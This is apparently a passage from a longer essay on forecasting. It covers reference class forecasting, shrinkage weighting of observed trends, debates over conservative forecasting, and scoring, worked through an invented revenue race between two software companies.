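In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out. If you are predicting a new novel's sales, its plot and author are the first kind of information, and the usual sales of novels are the second. Kahneman and Tversky thought neglecting the second kind was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. Forecasters now use the term "outside view" for an approach that starts from similar cases.

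*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, their curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

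Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving an intuitive estimate towards the average of the reference class. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can tell which of two books will sell better 80% of the time, the accuracy score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

They had not tested this procedure systematically. Flyvbjerg developed a related method, reference class forecasting, which the British government adopted for large transport projects in 2004. He used the cost overruns of 172 completed road projects to calculate that planners should add 15% to a budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 32% for an 80% chance. Consultants soon applied his figures for rail to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, raising the estimate from about £320 million to £400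 million. This showed that the method was practical, but its accuracy could not be checked until the line was built.

Just telling a forecaster to consider base rates may not help much. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four AI models from 2024 a hundred forecasting questions. Asking the models to start from a base rate improved their Brier scores by 0.011, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25, and the improvement could have been due to chance. The models had to supply the base rates themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how much a carefully measured one would help.

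### Choosing the reference class

A single event belongs to many classes, and each can give a different probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in a 1949 passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. For example, a publisher could compare a book with others by the same author, on the same topic, or of the same general type. A broad class provides more data, but its members may have little in common with the event being forecast.

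For the invented race, a reasonable reference class would be pairs of software companies in which the follower had between 40% and 60% of the leader's revenue. Someone who sees the results first can adjust those limits until the class gives the answer they want. They can do the same with the trend by choosing its starting date. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) cites a model that predicted rising fertility when it used five years of data and falling fertility when it used 30.

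The class should include every race that met the definition, not only the famous ones.

### How much of the trend to keep

The forecaster multiplies the observed drift by a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = *s*² / (*s*² + *K*²/*m*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of lasting monthly drifts across the reference class. If *s* is 0.03, about two-thirds of the races have a true drift between −0.03 and +0.03 a month. As before, *K* is the standard deviation of the monthly noise and *m* is the number of monthly changes, so *K*²/*m* is the error variance of the observed drift.

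The formula comes from balancing two errors:

1. Multiplying the observed drift by a weight *w* also multiplies its random error by *w*. The error variance becomes *w*²*K*²/*m*.
2. It also removes a share 1 − *w* of the true drift. If drifts in the class average zero, their average square is *s*², so this adds (1 − *w*)²*s*² to the squared error.
3. The total, *w*²*K*²/*m* + (1 − *w*)²*s*², is smallest when *w* × *K*²/*m* = (1 − *w*) × *s*².
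4. Solving for *w* gives the formula. The variance that remains in the estimated drift is *w* × *K*²/*m*.

In a class centred on zero, followers are as likely to lose ground as to gain it. If followers of this size usually gained 0.01 a month, the forecaster would move the estimate towards 0.01 instead.

Forecasters can estimate *s* from past races. Suppose six-month measurements of drift in those races have a standard deviation of 0.051, and so a variance of 0.0026. Noise accounts for *K*²/*m* = 0.0017 of that. The remaining 0.0009 is the variance of the true drifts, so their standard deviation, *s*, is 0.03.

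*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) tested this kind of weighting on baseball. It used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 attempts each to forecast their averages for the rest of the season. Keeping only 21% of each player's difference from the group average reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved 15 of the 18 forecasts.

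The method made the forecast worse for the best hitter, Roberto Clemente. He had averaged .400, the method predicted .290, and he went on to average .346. His record from other years had already shown that he was exceptional. When Efron and Morris limited how far the method could move any one estimate, one version predicted .334. Similarly, a follower with strong outside evidence in its favour, such as a clearly better product, may deserve more weight than the formula gives it.

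### The invented race, two years ahead

With *s* = 0.03, *K* = 0.10 and six months of data,

weight = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00167) = 0.35.

The observed drift of 0.10 a month therefore becomes 0.035, and the expected crossing moves from about seven months away to about 20. The central forecast for the log gap after 24 months is 0.69 − 24 × 0.035 = −0.15, which puts the follower's revenue at 1.16 times the leader's.

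The variance of that forecast is 0.24 from future noise plus 24² × 0.35 × 0.00167 = 0.34 from the remaining uncertainty about the drift, for a total of 0.58. The standard deviation is therefore 0.76, which gives the follower a 58% chance of leading. The 90% interval for its revenue runs from a third of the leader's to four times as much, compared with a range of 0.6 to 50 times from the trend alone.

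The reference class and today's gap alone would give the follower a 21% chance. Six months of data raise that chance by 37 percentage points, but don't make the follower a strong favourite. These figures assume *K* is known. The earlier 91% allowed for uncertainty in *K*, and would otherwise have been 94%.

More data would justify keeping more of the trend. In the next table, the average observed drift is still 0.10 and today's gap is the same.

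| Months of data | Weight | Drift used | Expected crossing | Chance that the follower leads in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 20 months | 58% |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.052 | 13 months | 79% |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.076 | 9 months | 97% |

The answer depends just as heavily on *s*. With six months of data:

| *s* | Weight | Drift used | Expected crossing | Chance that the follower leads in two years |
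|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 10 years | 15% |
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 3 years | 36% |
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 20 months | 58% |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 12 months | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.086 | 8 months | 91% |

The leader is the favourite if *s* is below about 0.026. Two people who agree on every revenue figure can therefore disagree about who will probably lead if they differ on how often fast trends last.

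The value of 0.03 is an assumption, and real data could support a lower one. If drifts in the class had a correlation of 0.30 from one year to the next, as company sales growth did, *s* would be about 0.019 and the follower's chance about 34%. Sales growth is only a rough guide to the gap between two rivals.

### Allowing for a change of regime

The calculation assumes that the drift, whatever it is, stays the same for two years. Kahneman and Tversky observed that experts often assume normal conditions without saying so, which makes their ranges too narrow. They also cited a review of studies in which the true value typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than a quarter of the time.

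The possibility of a shock that could help either company widens the forecast range but has little effect on which company is the favourite. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shock, such as a merger or a new law, that moves the log gap by 1 in either direction. This adds 0.2 to the variance. The 90% interval for the follower's revenue widens to between about 0.27 and 4.9 times the leader's, but the follower's chance of finishing ahead only falls from 58% to 57%.

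An event that ends the trend matters much more. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, describes a series as a run of segments, each with its own constant trend. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that a new drift from the same reference class replaces the current one. The average drift would then last about 20 months, and the follower's chance would fall to about 39%.

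Whether to make this second adjustment depends on the period over which the forecaster measured *s*. If *s* measures how much drifts differed over full two-year periods, it already excludes most short-lived drifts, and the forecaster can keep the 58% estimate. If *s* came from six-month periods, 39% is closer to the right answer.

### The case for caution, and its critics

Armstrong and colleagues argue for this kind of restraint in general. Their Golden Rule of Forecasting is to be conservative, which they define as being consistent with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They derive 28 guidelines from this rule and report that 102 of 105 papers with relevant experiments support them. Ignoring a single guideline raised forecast errors by more than 40% on average.

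When a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, one guideline recommends damping the trend towards zero and averaging it with trends from similar series. The evidence comes from a study of new medicines that used 13 weeks of sales to forecast sales for the first year. Forecasts based on the average growth of similar products had errors 43% lower than those from a standard marketing model.

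Gardner, who helped invent the damped trend, considers this guideline too cautious. He forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and after a merger or policy change he often has little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth. He also points out that every real change of direction looks like a short-term trend at first.

In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) accept the advice for average situations but not as an automatic rule. They tested several methods on 998 monthly series. On the stable ones, ARIMA, a fairly complex method, was about 35% more accurate than some simpler methods. They also judged that many of the guidelines had little evidence behind them.

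In their reply, *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) noted that a damped trend had done best overall in that test. They acknowledged that the guideline on long horizons rested on one comparative study, but found its logic compelling. They also agreed with Goodwin's suggestion, in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* (2015), that researchers should examine whether the rule applies to probabilities and prediction intervals. A forecast of who will lead a race is a probability, so the evidence for the Golden Rule applies to it only indirectly.

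Part of Gardner's objection doesn't apply to the weighting formula, because the formula doesn't reduce every short trend by the same amount. If *K* were 0.01 instead of 0.10, the weight after six months would be 0.98. Armstrong and colleagues likewise say that damping isn't conservative when a trend has strong and lasting causes, or when a company has just introduced a much better product.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI even sooner than the full trend predicted, so a more cautious forecast that assumed a weaker trend would have been less accurate.

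### A technology without precedent

People who expect AI to transform the economy may reply that no past race is a valid comparison. Flyvbjerg accepts that a reference class is harder to find for a new and unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes.

Changing the question can sometimes make it easier to find a base rate. Kahneman and Tversky suggest forecasting the percentage by which a new product will exceed its development budget, rather than its total cost, because overruns are easier to compare across technologies. Similarly, there is no good precedent for the AI industry's total revenue in ten years, but there are many cases of one company gaining on another.

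A forecaster who is unsure which class is right can use several. Suppose *s* is 0.01 for manufacturing, 0.03 for business software and 0.05 for personal computing. Weighting the three classes equally gives the follower a 51% chance. But a drift as fast as 0.10 is more likely in a class where drifts vary widely, so personal computing should get more weight. This raises the chance to 62%, although the adjustment is valid only if nobody chose the race because of its fast drift.

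Someone who rejects every reference class can make *s* extremely large. The weight then approaches 1 and the follower's chance returns to 94%, so the forecast becomes more certain even though it uses less knowledge of how such races behave. That certainty comes from assuming that the drift will last for two years, which six months of data can't establish. Past experience of trends continuing can't support that assumption either if the technology is so new that past races are irrelevant.

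The objection is still partly right, because all the candidate classes might be misleading in the same way, and a wide *s* only expresses ignorance. The procedure will also rarely predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. That is a good reason to be cautious about predicting exceptional outcomes when missing one is about as bad as a false alarm. But someone preparing for a rare disaster may reasonably accept many false alarms, and should look at the edges of the range as well as the most likely winner.

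### Updating and scoring

When the seventh month's data arrives, the forecaster recalculates the average drift from all seven changes, raises the weight to 0.39 and starts from the new gap. The table shows three possible results and, for each, the follower's chance of leading on the original date, now 23 months away.

| Change in the seventh month | New expected crossing | Chance that the follower leads |
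|---|---|---|
| Gap closes by 0.14 | 14 months | 70% |
| Gap closes by 0.035, as expected | 19 months | 58% |
| Gap widens by 0.07 | 26 months | 45% |

An ordinary good or bad month therefore moves the forecast by about 12 percentage points. A forecaster who goes from 58% to 90% after one strong month needs a reason that isn't in the revenue figures, such as the leader losing its largest customer. Listing such reasons in advance makes it harder to invent one later. The list might include a price cut by either company, a clearly better product, or a change in how either company reports revenue.

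The result of a single race is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If the follower leads after two years, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 91% chance gets a Brier score of 0.02, while one who gave it 58% gets 0.35. Lower is better, and on this scale a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5. The first forecaster scores much better even if the true probability was 58%.

Over many races with a true chance of 58%, the more cautious forecaster's score would average 0.49 and the other's 0.71. That difference would reach twice its standard error after about 36 independent races. More would be needed for races between AI companies, which aren't fully independent because a chip shortage or a fall in investment can affect several at once.

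Kahneman and Tversky report that weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature contained the true value about as often as they should. They attribute this to repetition, since these forecasters often see similar conditions and soon learn what followed. People who forecast technology races get far fewer results and wait years for them. They can learn faster by also recording three- and six-month forecasts for every race in a class they chose beforehand and scoring them all together.
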